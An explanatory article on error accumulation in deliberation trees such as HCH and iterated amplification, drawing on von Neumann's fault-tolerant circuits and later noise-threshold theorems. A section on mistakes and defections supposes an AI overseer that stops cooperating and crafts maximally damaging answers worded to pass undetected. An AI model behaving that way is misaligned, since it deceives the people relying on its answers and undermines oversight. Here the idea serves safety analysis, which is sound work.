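# Fault-tolerant computation and error thresholds in deliberation trees

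## What is a deliberation tree, and why do rare errors matter in a large one?

A deliberation tree is a way of answering a question that is too hard for any one person by dividing the work among many. The person who receives the question may pose subquestions to other people, who may pose subquestions of their own, and the answers pass back up until the first person can combine them into a reply. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their operators want, study such trees because models can stand in for the people, which lets a tree grow far larger than any human organisation. Each added answerer is another possible source of error. Fault-tolerant computation is the branch of computer science that deals with the same problem in machines, where a correct result has to come from parts that sometimes fail. Its best-known results, the threshold theorems,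 give an error rate for each part below which redundancy keeps the whole computation reliable, however long it runs. Whether a deliberation tree also has a threshold depends on how closely people, or models imitating them, resemble the parts of a computer.

### How a question goes down the tree and an answer comes back

In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the example of asking whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. Suppose nobody in the tree knows. The overseer (the person, or the model imitating a person, who answers at one node of the tree) first asks a second overseer how to measure solubility, and the answer is to find how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The first overseer then asks separately how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in a litre, and gets the answers 360 grams and 2 kilograms. The first overseer compares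 the two figures and replies that sugar is about six times more soluble.

The root is the node where the question enters. The three overseers who answered subquestions sit one level below it, and any of them who got stuck could have asked subquestions in turn. The root overseer looked nothing up and only chose the questions and combined the answers, which is why mistakes from below can affect the verdict. If the sugar figure had come back as 1.8 kilograms, the verdict would have been the same, but with a ratio of five instead of nearly six. If it had come back as 200 grams, the root overseer would have named salt, and the message might have contained no sign of the mistake.

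Real uses would be less tidy. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sketched a tree for choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The root question splits into three others: which design is more useful, which costs more, and what risks each one carries. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and non-financial costs, and the construction question splits again into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. Combining the answers takes arithmetic and also value judgments, such as how much disruption now is worth how much saving later. Data on how a transit system turns out take ten years to arrive, so nobody can catch a bad answer at the root by comparing it with a known good one.

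### HCH and the model that imitates the tree

The idealised version of the tree is HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH*, which first appeared in January 2016. He imagined a person named Hugh who owns a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

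Readers immediately asked how this process ends, since the tree grows forever and nobody does any work if Hugh passes each question on unchanged. One commenter, Vaniver, suggested that Hugh answer whatever he can, split only the questions that are too complicated, and report failure when stuck. Given a mathematical conjecture, the first Hugh might see that three lemmas would settle it and ask for a proof of each. The copy who receives the first lemma might need three smaller ones, and further down a copy writes a proof directly. The scheme is wasteful, since different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times. It also needs the questions to get smaller. Christiano agreed that where they don't, even knowing everything about Hugh doesn't determine what HCH would answer, because more than one set of answers fits the definition.

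Another commenter asked what a limited version could do if it had ten levels and each person could ask ten questions and think for one day. Christiano guessed that it might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if the overseers could also pass each other pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion nodes, or about three million person-years of thought.

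Nobody could staff a tree that large. Iterated amplification is a training method meant to produce the tree's answers without running the tree. A person H receives a question, puts subquestions to several copies of a model X, and combines their answers. Christiano and colleagues write this team as Amplifyᴴ(X). They train X to predict the team's answer in one step, then start the next round with the improved X. At first X answers at random, so H is in effect working alone. X learns the simple answers first, H uses those to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those next.

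OpenAI's plain-language account of the method, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), uses the example of defending a computer network. A person splits the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. Many levels down, the question is only whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. Each round of training adds one level of splitting to what the model has already learned, so many rounds approximate a deep tree. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) describes HCH as the limit of this process, which training would reach only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited time.

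Imitation makes the tree practical to compute, but it doesn't remove the tree's errors. A wrong answer from the team becomes a training example for X, and in the next round H calls X several times. Christiano and colleagues observed this effect on a small scale in 2018, using toy problems and a hand-written program in place of H. One task was to follow an item through a fixed shuffle repeated up to 63 times. To find where the item is after 32 shuffles, the program asks where it is after 16, then asks where an item starting from that place will be after 16 more. Both answers have to be right. Accuracy was therefore slightly lower at each level than at the level below it, and these trees were only a few levels deep.

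### Mistakes and defections

An overseer can fail by being wrong or by no longer trying to help, and the two failures call for different remedies. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) distinguishes them by motive. An assistant who buys you apples in the belief that you like them, when you prefer oranges, has made a mistake but is still aligned, because the assistant was trying to do what you want. Knowing more would make the assistant better at helping you, but not more aligned.

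The other failure is rarer and worse. Christiano imagined many copies of himself working on a problem together. Each copy makes an honest effort and helps the group notice and correct its mistakes, a disposition alignment researchers call corrigibility. But he supposed that on one day in a million, a copy might feel an irresistible urge to see the world destroyed.

A mistaken overseer is still trying to help whoever is checking, and many honest mistakes, like the 1.8 kilograms of sugar, do little harm. An overseer who has stopped cooperating can look for the most damaging answer and word it so that it passes. The distinction is not always clear. Christiano called the definition of alignment "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system, and a reader who sees a figure of 200 grams cannot tell whether its author misread a table or lied. Still, someone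 designing a tree can hope that honest errors scatter and partly cancel, but has no grounds to hope for that from an adversary.

Christiano's 2016 work on reliability put a number on this second kind of failure. A policy, in this usage, is a rule that fixes what an agent does on every input, and a benign policy is one that behaves acceptably on all of them. Picking an overseer means drawing a policy from some distribution A. Christiano called A ε-close to benign if some distribution made up only of benign policies lies within total variation distance ε of it, which means that the two distributions never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any event. One can picture it as a mixture:

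A = (1 − ε) · B + ε · M

With probability 1 − ε the draw gives a benign policy B, and with probability ε it gives an adversarial policy M. The definition limits how often M is drawn but not how bad it is, so M could be the worst policy anyone could devise for that position in the tree. The definition is more generous in assuming that the draw does not depend on the question, which means there is no input on which A fails every time. Christiano described the formulation as crude, but it is precise enough to calculate with.

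### The arithmetic of size

Suppose a model makes a bad decision 1% of the time, and a team relies on ten such decisions, any one of which can ruin the outcome. The team fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If a second model is trained to imitate the team, faults included, a new team that relies on ten of that model's decisions fails 63% of the time. After one more round, the failure rate is above 99.99%. Christiano argued in 2016 that a naive combination of weak agents gains ability but loses reliability at every round, so even a tiny initial error rate can grow until failure is almost certain.

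A full tree behaves in the same way. If each overseer asks ten subquestions and there are six levels below the root, the number of nodes is

N = 1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁶ = 1,111,111.

If each of a tree's N nodes fails independently with probability ε, and any single failure spoils the result, the root is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N, or approximately 1 − e^(−εN) for small ε. When ε is one in a million, Christiano's figure for the bad day, εN is 1.11 and the root is wrong about 67% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for shallower and deeper trees.

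| Levels below the root | Nodes | Chance that the root is wrong, at ε = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,111 | 0.11% |
| 4 | 11,111 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 111,111 | 10.5% |
| 6 | 1,111,111 | 67% |
| 7 | 11,111,111 | 99.998% |

The passage from a tree one would trust to a tree that is nearly always wrong takes about three levels. The reason shows up if one follows the error upward. Write p for the chance that a subtree returns a bad answer. Its parent has ten such subtrees and can also fail by itself, so the parent's answer is bad with probability

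1 − (1 − ε)(1 − p)¹⁰ ≈ 10p + ε,

as long as p is small. Each level multiplies the error by roughly ten. To hold the six-level tree to a 1% chance of failure, each overseer would have to fail no more than about once in 110 million answers, and a seventh level would push that to once in 1.1 billion. Without some form of correction, then, there is no fixed degree of care that suffices for trees of every depth.

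The assumption that any failure spoils the whole result is too severe for honest mistakes. A poor estimate of bus waiting times five levels down will seldom reverse the choice between two transit designs, and an attentive overseer may reject it. The assumption is sensible when planning for an adversarial policy. The 67% figure is best read as describing a tree in which nobody ever catches an error.

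### Christiano's comparison with computers

The same arithmetic applies to computers, which take far more steps, yet people rely on them. Christiano made this comparison in October 2016, noting that a large computation will almost certainly contain some errors, but that this is not a problem for the theory of computing because redundant computation can correct them. The simplest method is to compute everything three times and take the majority answer. This triples the amount of computation, and the result is wrong only if at least two of the three copies fail, which happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. For ε of one in a million, this is about three in a trillion. If every answer in the six-level tree came from such a vote, the root would be wrong in about one run in 300,000, compared with two runs in three without voting.

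That figure assumes that the vote itself never fails. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to do without this assumption, at least for machines. The figure also assumes that all copies that work correctly give the same answer. This is true of circuits, but three honest overseers who compare two transit designs will write three different reports, so no report will have a majority. Christiano saw this and thought that the overseers would have to talk and negotiate a consensus before voting, which made the problem much subtler than its counterpart in computing.

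The comparison was from the start a hope that similar redundancy could repair the occasional errors that a long deliberation is bound to contain. If it can, Christiano thought, then capability amplification, which combines many weak answerers into a slower but more capable one, is a plausible route to AI systems that are both powerful and aligned. Otherwise, cascading failures might well defeat any plan for building a powerful aligned agent out of weak aligned ones.

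## How did von Neumann get reliable results from unreliable parts?

In a machine, the component that counts the votes can fail like any other, and a second vote to check the first has the same weakness. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, called this a "Who will watch the watchman" situation.

Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, found two ways to get reliable results from unreliable parts. The text comes from five lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952 and was first printed in 1956. He was as interested in brains as in computers. A single fault in a computer of the time usually turned the output to gibberish, as Shannon noted, whereas a brain keeps working after injuries that destroy large parts of it.

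The physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann, whom von Neumann thanked for discussions in 1951, partly prompted his work. In an interview for Web of Stories, Gell-Mann recalled an extreme version of the problem. The units took majority votes, each was right only slightly more than half the time, and the physicists wired them together more or less at random. They hoped to prove that adding more and more units would make the whole reliable, and von Neumann visited as their consultant.

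### How the parts fail

Von Neumann's components are gates with a few inputs and one output, and every wire carries either a 0 or a 1. Each gate gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of its inputs and the other gates. We can assume that ε is below one half, because a gate that is wrong 90% of the time computes the opposite function correctly 90% of the time.

His first example is a memory, a single gate whose output feeds back into its own input so that it keeps repeating one stored bit. Write ρ for the chance that the bit is still right after s cycles. Each cycle preserves the bit with probability 1 − ε and flips it otherwise, which gives

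ρ(s) − ½ = (1 − 2ε)^s · (ρ(0) − ½).

When ε is 1%, a bit that starts out correct has only a 57% chance of being correct after a hundred cycles, and that chance keeps falling towards 50%. Von Neumann thought "irrelevant" described this outcome better than "incorrect". A memory that is right half the time contains no information about the original bit, whereas one that was always wrong could be inverted to recover it.

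Errors also accumulate in a longer circuit unless something stops them, and any remedy has a limit. A single gate puts the final result on one wire, and that gate fails with probability ε, so no arrangement of the earlier gates can bring the final error below ε. Von Neumann called this an apparent limitation because it depends on the result being on one wire. He first asked how well a circuit can do under that restriction, and then removed it.

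### The majority gate

The majority gate has three inputs and outputs whichever value appears at least twice. Sun (2025) points out in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* that the gate computes AND when one input is fixed at 0 and OR when one input is fixed at 1. Majority and NOT gates are therefore enough to build any circuit.

Suppose each input wire is wrong with probability at most η. The output can be wrong only if the gate fails or at least one input is wrong, so the chance of a wrong output is at most

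ε + 3η.

This bound always holds, and it can be close to the actual error when the gate is calculating. If the correct inputs are 1, 1 and 0, corrupting either 1 changes the result, because the third input is already 0. The bound is always larger than η, so it grows with every layer, just as the error 10p + ε grew in a deliberation tree where nobody catches a mistake. With perfect inputs and ε at 0.1%, it exceeds one third after six layers.

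Voting is different. Von Neumann required two things of the inputs: that all three should carry the same value if nothing has gone wrong, and that their errors are independent. As in the simple triple vote, the chance that at least two are wrong is then

Θ = 3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³.

There are two ways to get a wrong output. Either the gate works and most of its inputs are wrong, or most of its inputs are right and the gate fails. (If the inputs are mostly wrong and the gate also fails, the two mistakes cancel.) The output error is therefore

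(1 − ε)Θ + ε(1 − Θ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

For small η this is roughly ε + 3η², which is lower than the general bound because η is squared. If the inputs are wrong 1% of the time and the gate fails 0.1% of the time, the general bound is 3.1%, while a vote among independent copies is wrong about 0.13% of the time.

### Why the critical value is one in six

Now let a circuit repeat the vote many times, always on three independent copies of the previous result. Call the formula above f(η). To find where the error settles, one looks for values that a vote leaves unchanged, so that f(η) = η. One of them is always η = ½, because voting on coin tosses gives another coin toss. Dividing that solution out leaves a quadratic,

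(1 − 2ε)η² − (1 − 2ε)η + ε = 0,

whose solutions are

η = ½ · (1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

When ε is below 1/6, there are two of these, one on each side of ½. Von Neumann called the lower one η₀, and for small ε it is about ε + 3ε². Repeated voting therefore brings the error down almost to the failure rate of a single gate. It can't go below that rate because the last gate can itself fail. When ε is above 1/6, the square root has no real value and the only solution left is ½, where the output is no better than a coin toss. The table shows what happens to a signal that starts out wrong 30% of the time, for values of ε below and above 1/6.

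| Votes taken | Error with ε = 8% | Error with ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 35.3% |
| 3 | 18.6% | 37.1% |
| 5 | 13.5% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 10.8% | 44.3% |
| no limit | 10.7% | 50% |

With the gates in the right-hand column, the error reaches 30% after three votes even if the signal starts with no errors.

The number 1/6 comes from what happens close to a coin toss. Sun derives it from the slope of the error curve at ½. Suppose a signal is wrong with probability ½ − d, where d is small and measures how much the signal still favours the truth. A perfect vote among three copies multiplies d by 3/2. Noise in the gate then multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The signal gains overall only if

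(3/2)(1 − 2ε) > 1,

which is to say ε < 1/6. Above that value each vote destroys more information than it recovers.

Gell-Mann's units are right 51% of the time, so their ε is 49%, which is too high for three-input gates to compute reliably. By the same formula, even with gates well below the limit, repeated voting raises the error to 1 − η₀ if more than half the copies of a signal start out wrong. Voting strengthens whichever value most of the copies share, whether it is right or wrong.

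### From voting to calculating

A circuit that only votes can store a bit but can't compute anything. To compute, a circuit also needs gates whose inputs can differ even when they are all correct, and for those gates we have only the bound ε + 3η. Von Neumann therefore put a layer of votes before each layer of computation.

He built the circuit up one layer at a time. Suppose there is already a protected version of everything except the last layer, and that each of its output wires is wrong with probability at most η. Make three copies of it. Majority gates compare the matching outputs, which reduces the error to f(η), and the last layer then calculates from the results, which raises the error to at most ε + 3f(η). If this is no greater than η, the designer can add another layer in the same way, and then another, without the error ever rising above η. The whole scheme depends on finding an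 η for which

ε + 3f(η) ≤ η.

For ε of 0.41%, an error bound η of 2% is stable. The vote cuts the error to 0.53% and the calculation raises it back to 2%, so the circuit can be any depth. For ε of 1%, no bound is stable. One that starts at 2% rises to 4.3% after one vote and one calculation, then to 5.6%, 6.7%, 7.8%, 9.0% and higher with further rounds. Von Neumann found that a stable bound exists only up to ε = 0.73%, where the stable error is 6%.

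That is more than twenty times stricter than 1/6, because each vote must now undo the threefold increase in error that a calculation can cause. Von Neumann did not treat the figure as absolute, since taking several votes before each calculation would relax it. He did consider 1/6 essential, because beyond it the gate improves nothing even under the best conditions. Later proofs, listed in Tan, Ho and Chuang's *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023), raised the limit for calculation in tree-shaped circuits to 1/6.

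The cost is a bigger problem. Voting layers only about double the depth of the circuit, but each new layer requires three copies of everything before it, and each copy already contains three copies of what came earlier. A circuit with μ layers therefore needs about 3^μ times as many gates. Von Neumann did not think 160 consecutive steps excessive even for an ordinary calculation, and 3¹⁶⁰ is about 2 × 10⁷⁶, somewhat more than the number of electrons he supposed the universe to contain. At 200 steps the factor is above 10⁹⁵. He called the procedure impractical, and Shannon thought it important only for logic. (Deliberation trees are much shallower. In a tree with six levels below the root, tripling at each level means asking every bottom question 729 times.)

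### Bundles of wires

Von Neumann's other design, which he called multiplexing, avoids both the exponential growth in the number of components and the limit on reliability set by the last gate. Each message is carried by a bundle of N wires. The designer chooses a small critical level Δ, and the bundle counts as 1 if at least a fraction 1 − Δ of its wires carry a 1, and as 0 if at most a fraction Δ do. Anything in between is a malfunction.

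To calculate with bundles, one replaces each gate with N copies working in parallel. The first copy takes the first wire of every input bundle, the second copy takes the second wire, and so on. If nearly all the input wires are right, nearly all the output wires will be too, though a slightly larger fraction will be wrong. Von Neumann illustrates this with majority gates and bundles of five wires, with Δ at one fifth. Two of the input bundles are meant to be 1 but have one wrong wire each, and the third bundle is 0. If the two wrong wires are in different positions, two of the five gates receive only a single 1 and output 0. The output bundle then has three wires at 1 and two at 0, which is an undecided message. This happens even though every gate works correctly and both bundles meant to be 1 are within the allowed error, because the output combines the errors from both.

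Each computing step needs a restoring step after it, which only moves the bundle of wires back towards all 0s or all 1s. The restoring step also uses majority gates. It groups the bundle's wires into threes, takes the majority of each three, and splits each result into three wires again, so the bundle keeps its size. If a fraction α of the wires were wrong before this step and the gates work, about 3α² − 2α³ are wrong after it. A bundle with 7% of its wires wrong comes out with 1.4% wrong. The largest improvement, 9.6 percentage points, occurs when about 21% are wrong. Von Neumann compared this separation of computing and restoring with the electronics of his day, in which some vacuum tubes detected or switched signals and others only amplified them.

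With bundles, the last gate no longer limits reliability, because the last layer contains N gates and many of them must fail together to change the message. This limit returns if the answer is needed on a single wire. In *High-Threshold Low-Overhead Fault-Tolerant Classical Computation and the Replacement of Measurements*, Cruikshank and Jacobs (2016) used protected bundles to control other devices through single signals, and each signal's error rose back to roughly that of one majority gate.

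### The shuffle

The formula 3α² − 2α³ assumes that the three wires entering a gate go wrong independently, but a restoring step breaks that independence. The three output wires from one gate are copies of each other, so when the gate fails, all three are wrong. If they go together into one gate of the next restoring step, all of that gate's inputs are wrong. Cruikshank and Jacobs note that repeating the vote on the same three bits can only make matters worse, since each round adds a new chance of failure and corrects nothing.

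Von Neumann's remedy was to shuffle the wires between steps, so that the three wires from one gate go to three different gates. A random shuffle nearly always does this in a large bundle. With N wires in the bundle, the chance that at least two of a gate's three inputs come from the same earlier gate is about 6/N, or 0.2% for 3,000 wires.

Von Neumann went back to the memory to show what happens without the shuffle. If each wire of a bundle returns to the gate it came from, the bundle amounts to N separate one-gate memories. Each stores its own mistakes, and a bit stored in all of them fades as fast as it would in one. In such a network, he wrote, "the machine remembers its mistakes, so to speak". Shuffling the wires spreads the mistakes among gates whose other inputs are still good, and the next vote removes them.

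A machine's wiring is fixed, so its shuffle isn't random, and von Neumann did not prove that a fixed shuffle with the right properties exists. He suggested one that numbers the wires in binary and moves the last digit of each number to the front, but he said only that it was plausible. Real randomness would require either changing the connections at every step or building different wiring for each step, and engineers long counted this against the method. Cruikshank and Jacobs eventually avoided the need for randomness by arranging groups of three wires as points in a cube and applying the votes along each of its three directions in turn. With 81 wires, this tolerated gate failure rates of about 15%, close to the ideal 1/6. With ε at 1%, a stored bit was lost about three times in 100 billion restoring steps.

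### How large a bundle has to be

For his numerical analysis, von Neumann switched to the NAND gate, which he knew as the Sheffer stroke. It has two inputs and outputs 0 only when both are 1. Any circuit can be built from NAND gates alone, and two inputs are easier to analyse than three. Because the gate inverts its input, the restoring step takes two layers, so each original gate becomes one computing layer and two restoring layers of N gates each.

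The best critical level was 7%, meaning that a bundle counts as 1 if at least 93% of its wires are at 1, and as 0 if at most 7% are. The largest tolerable ε is then 0.0107. Von Neumann gave this result without the full calculation, but his formulas for the averages show where it comes from. In the worst acceptable case for two inputs that should both be 1, 93% of the wires of each are at 1, and the output should be 0. With ε at 0.5%, the computing layer leaves 13.9% of its wires at 1, well above the 7% limit. The first restoring layer inverts this to 97.6%, and the second brings it down to 5.2%, within the limit. With ε at 1.07%, the same three layers end at 7.0%. Restoration then barely offsets the computing layer's errors, and any more noise pushes the bundle into the undecided zone, however many wires it has. A later analysis raised the limit for NAND gates to 0.08856, and PRISM's *NAND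 Multiplexing* gives both figures.

Below the limit, the number of wires determines how often enough gates fail by chance to cross the remaining gap. In a bundle of 10,000 wires with ε at 0.5%, an average of 50 gates fail in each layer, with a standard deviation of about 7. The average number of failures grows in proportion to the number of wires, N, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √N, so the fraction of gates that fail in a large bundle stays very close to the average. The chance of a malfunction falls roughly exponentially as wires are added. The table gives some of von Neumann's results for ε = 0.5%, with the corrected values that Michael Godfrey calculated for the 2010 edition after finding an error in one of the formulas.

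| Wires in a bundle | Chance of malfunction, von Neumann | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 3.0 × 10⁻² |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

Small bundles are unreliable. Even with a thousand wires, a unit malfunctions about 3% of the time, several times more often than the single gate it replaces. These figures also rest on an approximation that holds only for large bundles. The PRISM study used a program that checks every possible state of a system to compute exact results for bundles of 20, 40 and 60 wires. At those sizes, the results also depend on how one models the shuffle. An earlier analysis drew each gate's input at random from the whole bundle, allowing the same wire to be drawn twice, and reached different conclusions about reliability than it would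 have with a true shuffle.

Von Neumann applied his table to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each of which acts once every five microseconds. For the machine to average eight hours between errors, its tubes must act about 1.4 × 10¹³ times without a malfunction, so each action may fail with a probability of no more than 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Achieving this requires about 14,000 wires in every bundle. With three layers per gate, the machine would need about 105 million tubes instead of 2,500. But adding only 25% more wires would make it 1,600 times as reliable.

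His estimate for the human nervous system was similar. He assumed 10¹³ units that each act ten times a second, and allowed one serious error in 10,000 years, which required bundles of about 28,000 wires. He concluded that almost any demanding task needs bundles of about 20,000 wires, give or take a third. Bundles that large were out of the question for vacuum tubes, though not obviously for nerve cells. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

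The bundle size changes so little because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. A computation that takes L reliable gates therefore needs on the order of L log L noisy ones, whereas the tripling scheme multiplies the number of gates by 3^μ. Von Neumann's argument for this was heuristic. According to Pippenger's *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (1986), Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved the result and also found functions for which no design can do better.

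### The constant error rate

All of these limits assume that every gate has the same probability of failing, ε, at every moment. Early in the lectures, von Neumann mentioned a weaker assumption that he considered much more realistic, but he then used the simpler one. Under the weaker assumption, failures may depend on the state of the network and on one another, as long as a gate's chance of failing is at most ε in any particular state. Pippenger's proof that tree-shaped circuits can compute reliably needs only something close to this weaker assumption. The failure rate may vary with the data, provided it stays below the bound whatever the other gates have done.

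Some variation in a gate's failure rate is therefore harmless. If a gate fails 0.1% of the time on most inputs and 0.4% on a few, one can treat it as if it failed 0.4% of the time on every input. But a low average failure rate is not enough. Suppose a gate always fails on one input pattern in a thousand and never on the others. Its average is still 0.1%, but when that pattern arrives, all N copies of the gate receive it and give the wrong output, so there are no correct wires for a shuffle to mix in. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) contains a related result for networks of simple model neurons. Replicating the network protects it against a stray wrong copy, which the next layer outvotes, but does not increase its tolerance to systematic errors.

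Von Neumann called the constant ε "an unrealistic assumption." A NAND gate may well fail more often when both inputs are 1 than when only one is. Its failure rate may also change with time, its surroundings and its history, and is likely to differ from one component to the next. Von Neumann did not attempt a proper treatment, which he thought would require finding the conditions under which each component works, then finding where those conditions overlap, and only then starting on the statistics.

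## How much noise can a tree of gates tolerate?

Von Neumann's bundles work because a gate can send its output to several places, but in a deliberation tree an answer goes only to the overseer who asked for it. Computer scientists call a circuit with this restriction a formula. Each gate's output feeds only one other gate, so the gates form a tree with the final output at the root and the inputs at the leaves. The same input may appear at many leaves, just as many overseers may look up the same fact.

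### Life without reuse

A formula that needs an intermediate result in two places has to compute it twice. If every step in a chain of twenty uses the previous result twice, a circuit needs 20 gates and a formula needs just over a million. HCH has the same problem when different branches prove the same lemma. Voting in a formula also requires all the extra gates of von Neumann's tripling scheme.

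In exchange, a formula gets independent errors without a shuffle. Two branches that meet at a gate have no gates in common, so for any given input, a failure in one branch doesn't change the chance of an error in the other. Pippenger (1988) relied on this independence in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, which gave the first proof that no formula can compute reliably when noise exceeds some level below 50%. In a circuit that reuses outputs, one failed gate can corrupt both branches, so Pippenger's proof doesn't work for circuits, but Tomás Feder soon extended the result to them by another method.

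Reusing gate outputs saves many gates, but it may not help a circuit tolerate more noise. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, conjectured that circuits and formulas built from 2-input gates have the same noise threshold. Shutty, Wootters and Hayden (2018), in *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity*, knew of no set of gates for which the two thresholds differ.

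### The exact thresholds

These theorems use "reliable" in a weak sense. Gates with error rate ε can compute reliably if a single error bound below 50% can be met for every function on every input. Repeated three-way voting with gates that fail 16% of the time settles at an error of 38%, which counts as reliable because it does not get worse with depth.

Von Neumann suspected that three-input gates could not compute reliably at ε = 1/6 or above. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved this for formulas and showed that any lower rate is tolerable. Their impossibility proof uses the fact that at most 3⁹ = 19,683 leaves can be fewer than ten gates from the root. If a function depends on 19,684 inputs, at least one of them must therefore pass through ten or more gates on every path. When the other inputs are fixed so that the answer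 depends on that one alone, the formula only has to carry a single bit through ten noisy gates. Hajek and Weller showed that at ε ≥ 1/6, no three-input gate does this better than a majority gate voting on independent copies. At ε = 20%, ten rounds of voting leave an error of 42%, so every formula for such a function is wrong at least 42% of the time on some input. This error approaches 50% as the number of inputs grows.

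For the other half of the theorem, Hajek and Weller needed a gate that could compute with very unreliable inputs. When gate noise is just below 1/6, even repeated voting leaves each wire wrong nearly half the time. An ordinary NAND gate should output 0 when both inputs are 1, but if each input is wrong 40% of the time, it receives two 1s only 36% of the time. Hajek and Weller's gate uses its third input for a second copy of one of the two values. When the copies agree, it computes NAND as usual. When they disagree, it outputs 0 in three cases out of four, which offsets NAND's tendency to output 1 in three cases out of four. With the same unreliable inputs and no noise of its own, this gate is right at least 52% of the time, whatever the correct values are. Noise in the gate reduces this advantage over chance but doesn't remove it, and further votes can increase it again.

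Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended both halves to gates with any odd number of inputs k. The threshold is

β(k) = ½ − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2)),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items out of n. For k = 3 this gives ½ − 2/6 = 1/6, and for k = 5 it gives ½ − 8/30 = 7/30, or 23.3%.

More inputs raise the threshold because a larger vote amplifies a weak signal more. Suppose each of k copies is right with probability ½ + d, where d is small. One copy changes the result of the vote only if the other k − 1 are tied. The chance of a tie falls only in proportion to 1/√k, and any of the k copies might break it, so the vote multiplies d by roughly 0.8√k. The exact factor is 3/2 for three inputs and 15/8 for five. The threshold is still the value of ε at which noise in the gate cancels this gain. Gell-Mann's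 units, which are right 51% of the time, would need about 3,900 inputs each.

All this assumes that a gate with more inputs fails no more often than a gate with three. That may be true of transistors, but an overseer who reads five reports could well make more mistakes than one who reads three.

Two-input gates can't take a majority vote, because two copies can tie. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found that formulas of NAND gates can compute reliably below

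ε = (3 − √7)/4 ≈ 8.86%,

and cannot above it. Their restoring step combines four copies of a signal in two layers of NAND gates. It treats 0 and 1 differently. With perfect gates, it pushes a wire towards 1 only if the wire is already at 1 more than 61.8% of the time, and towards 0 if it is at 1 less often than that.

Evans and Pippenger left open whether other two-input gates might do better, and their impossibility proof assumed that the inputs were noisy as well. Unger proved the same limit for all sixteen two-input gates, even with perfect inputs. The proof was difficult because a gate above the threshold can sometimes strengthen a signal. In Unger's example, an OR gate with ε = 10% has two input wires that are each at 0 about 80% of the time. Each wire's chance of being 0 differs by 10 percentage points depending on the original bit. At the output, the difference grows to 12.8 points,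 but the output is at 0 only 61% of the time, and a second OR gate fed by two such wires reduces the difference to 12.6 points. Unger therefore tracked a quantity that combines the strength of the signal with how often the wire is at 0, and proved that no gate at or above the threshold can increase it.

### How a signal fades

Hajek and Weller's method depends on knowing which gate is best. Evans and Schulman (1999), in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, used a more general argument, which also covers circuits that reuse outputs. They measured how much information, from 0 to 1 bit, a wire carries about one input bit.

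A wire that matches the input with probability ½ + d carries about 2.9d² bits of information about it when d is small. Noise multiplies d by 1 − 2ε, so it multiplies the information by (1 − 2ε)². Evans and Schulman proved that stronger signals lose at least as large a share of their information. When ε is 10%, a gate passes on at most 64% of the information it would pass on without noise. Pippenger's 1988 proof used the weaker factor 1 − 2ε, which gives a limit of 1/3 on ε for three-input gates.

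Against this loss, an input can reach the output along several paths. As Sun sets out the proof, the contributions of the paths can at most add up:

information at the output ≤ sum over all paths of (1 − 2ε)^(2 × number of gates on the path).

A full tree of depth d with k inputs per gate has k^d paths from the leaves to the root, so the sum over all paths is [k(1 − 2ε)²]^d. These paths are divided among the function's n inputs, so at least one input accounts for no more than 1/n of the sum. If k(1 − 2ε)² is at most 1, the sum is at most 1 at any depth, and the output carries at most 1/n of a bit about some input it is supposed to depend on. Reliable computation is then impossible for large n.

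For three inputs, the critical case is 3(1 − 2ε)² = 1, which gives ε = 21.1%. At that level of noise, no circuit of three-input gates can compute any function of 13 or more inputs with an error of one third or less.

The 21.1% limit is higher than 1/6 because it accounts only for information lost to noise. A real gate also loses information when it compresses three bits into one. Three independent weak signals together carry information proportional to 3d². A majority vote turns them into one signal with an advantage of 1.5d, which carries information proportional to 2.25d², so a quarter is lost before any noise. Replacing 3 with 2.25 in the critical case gives exactly 1/6. The table compares the two results.

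| Inputs per gate | Exact threshold for formulas | Limit from signal decay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
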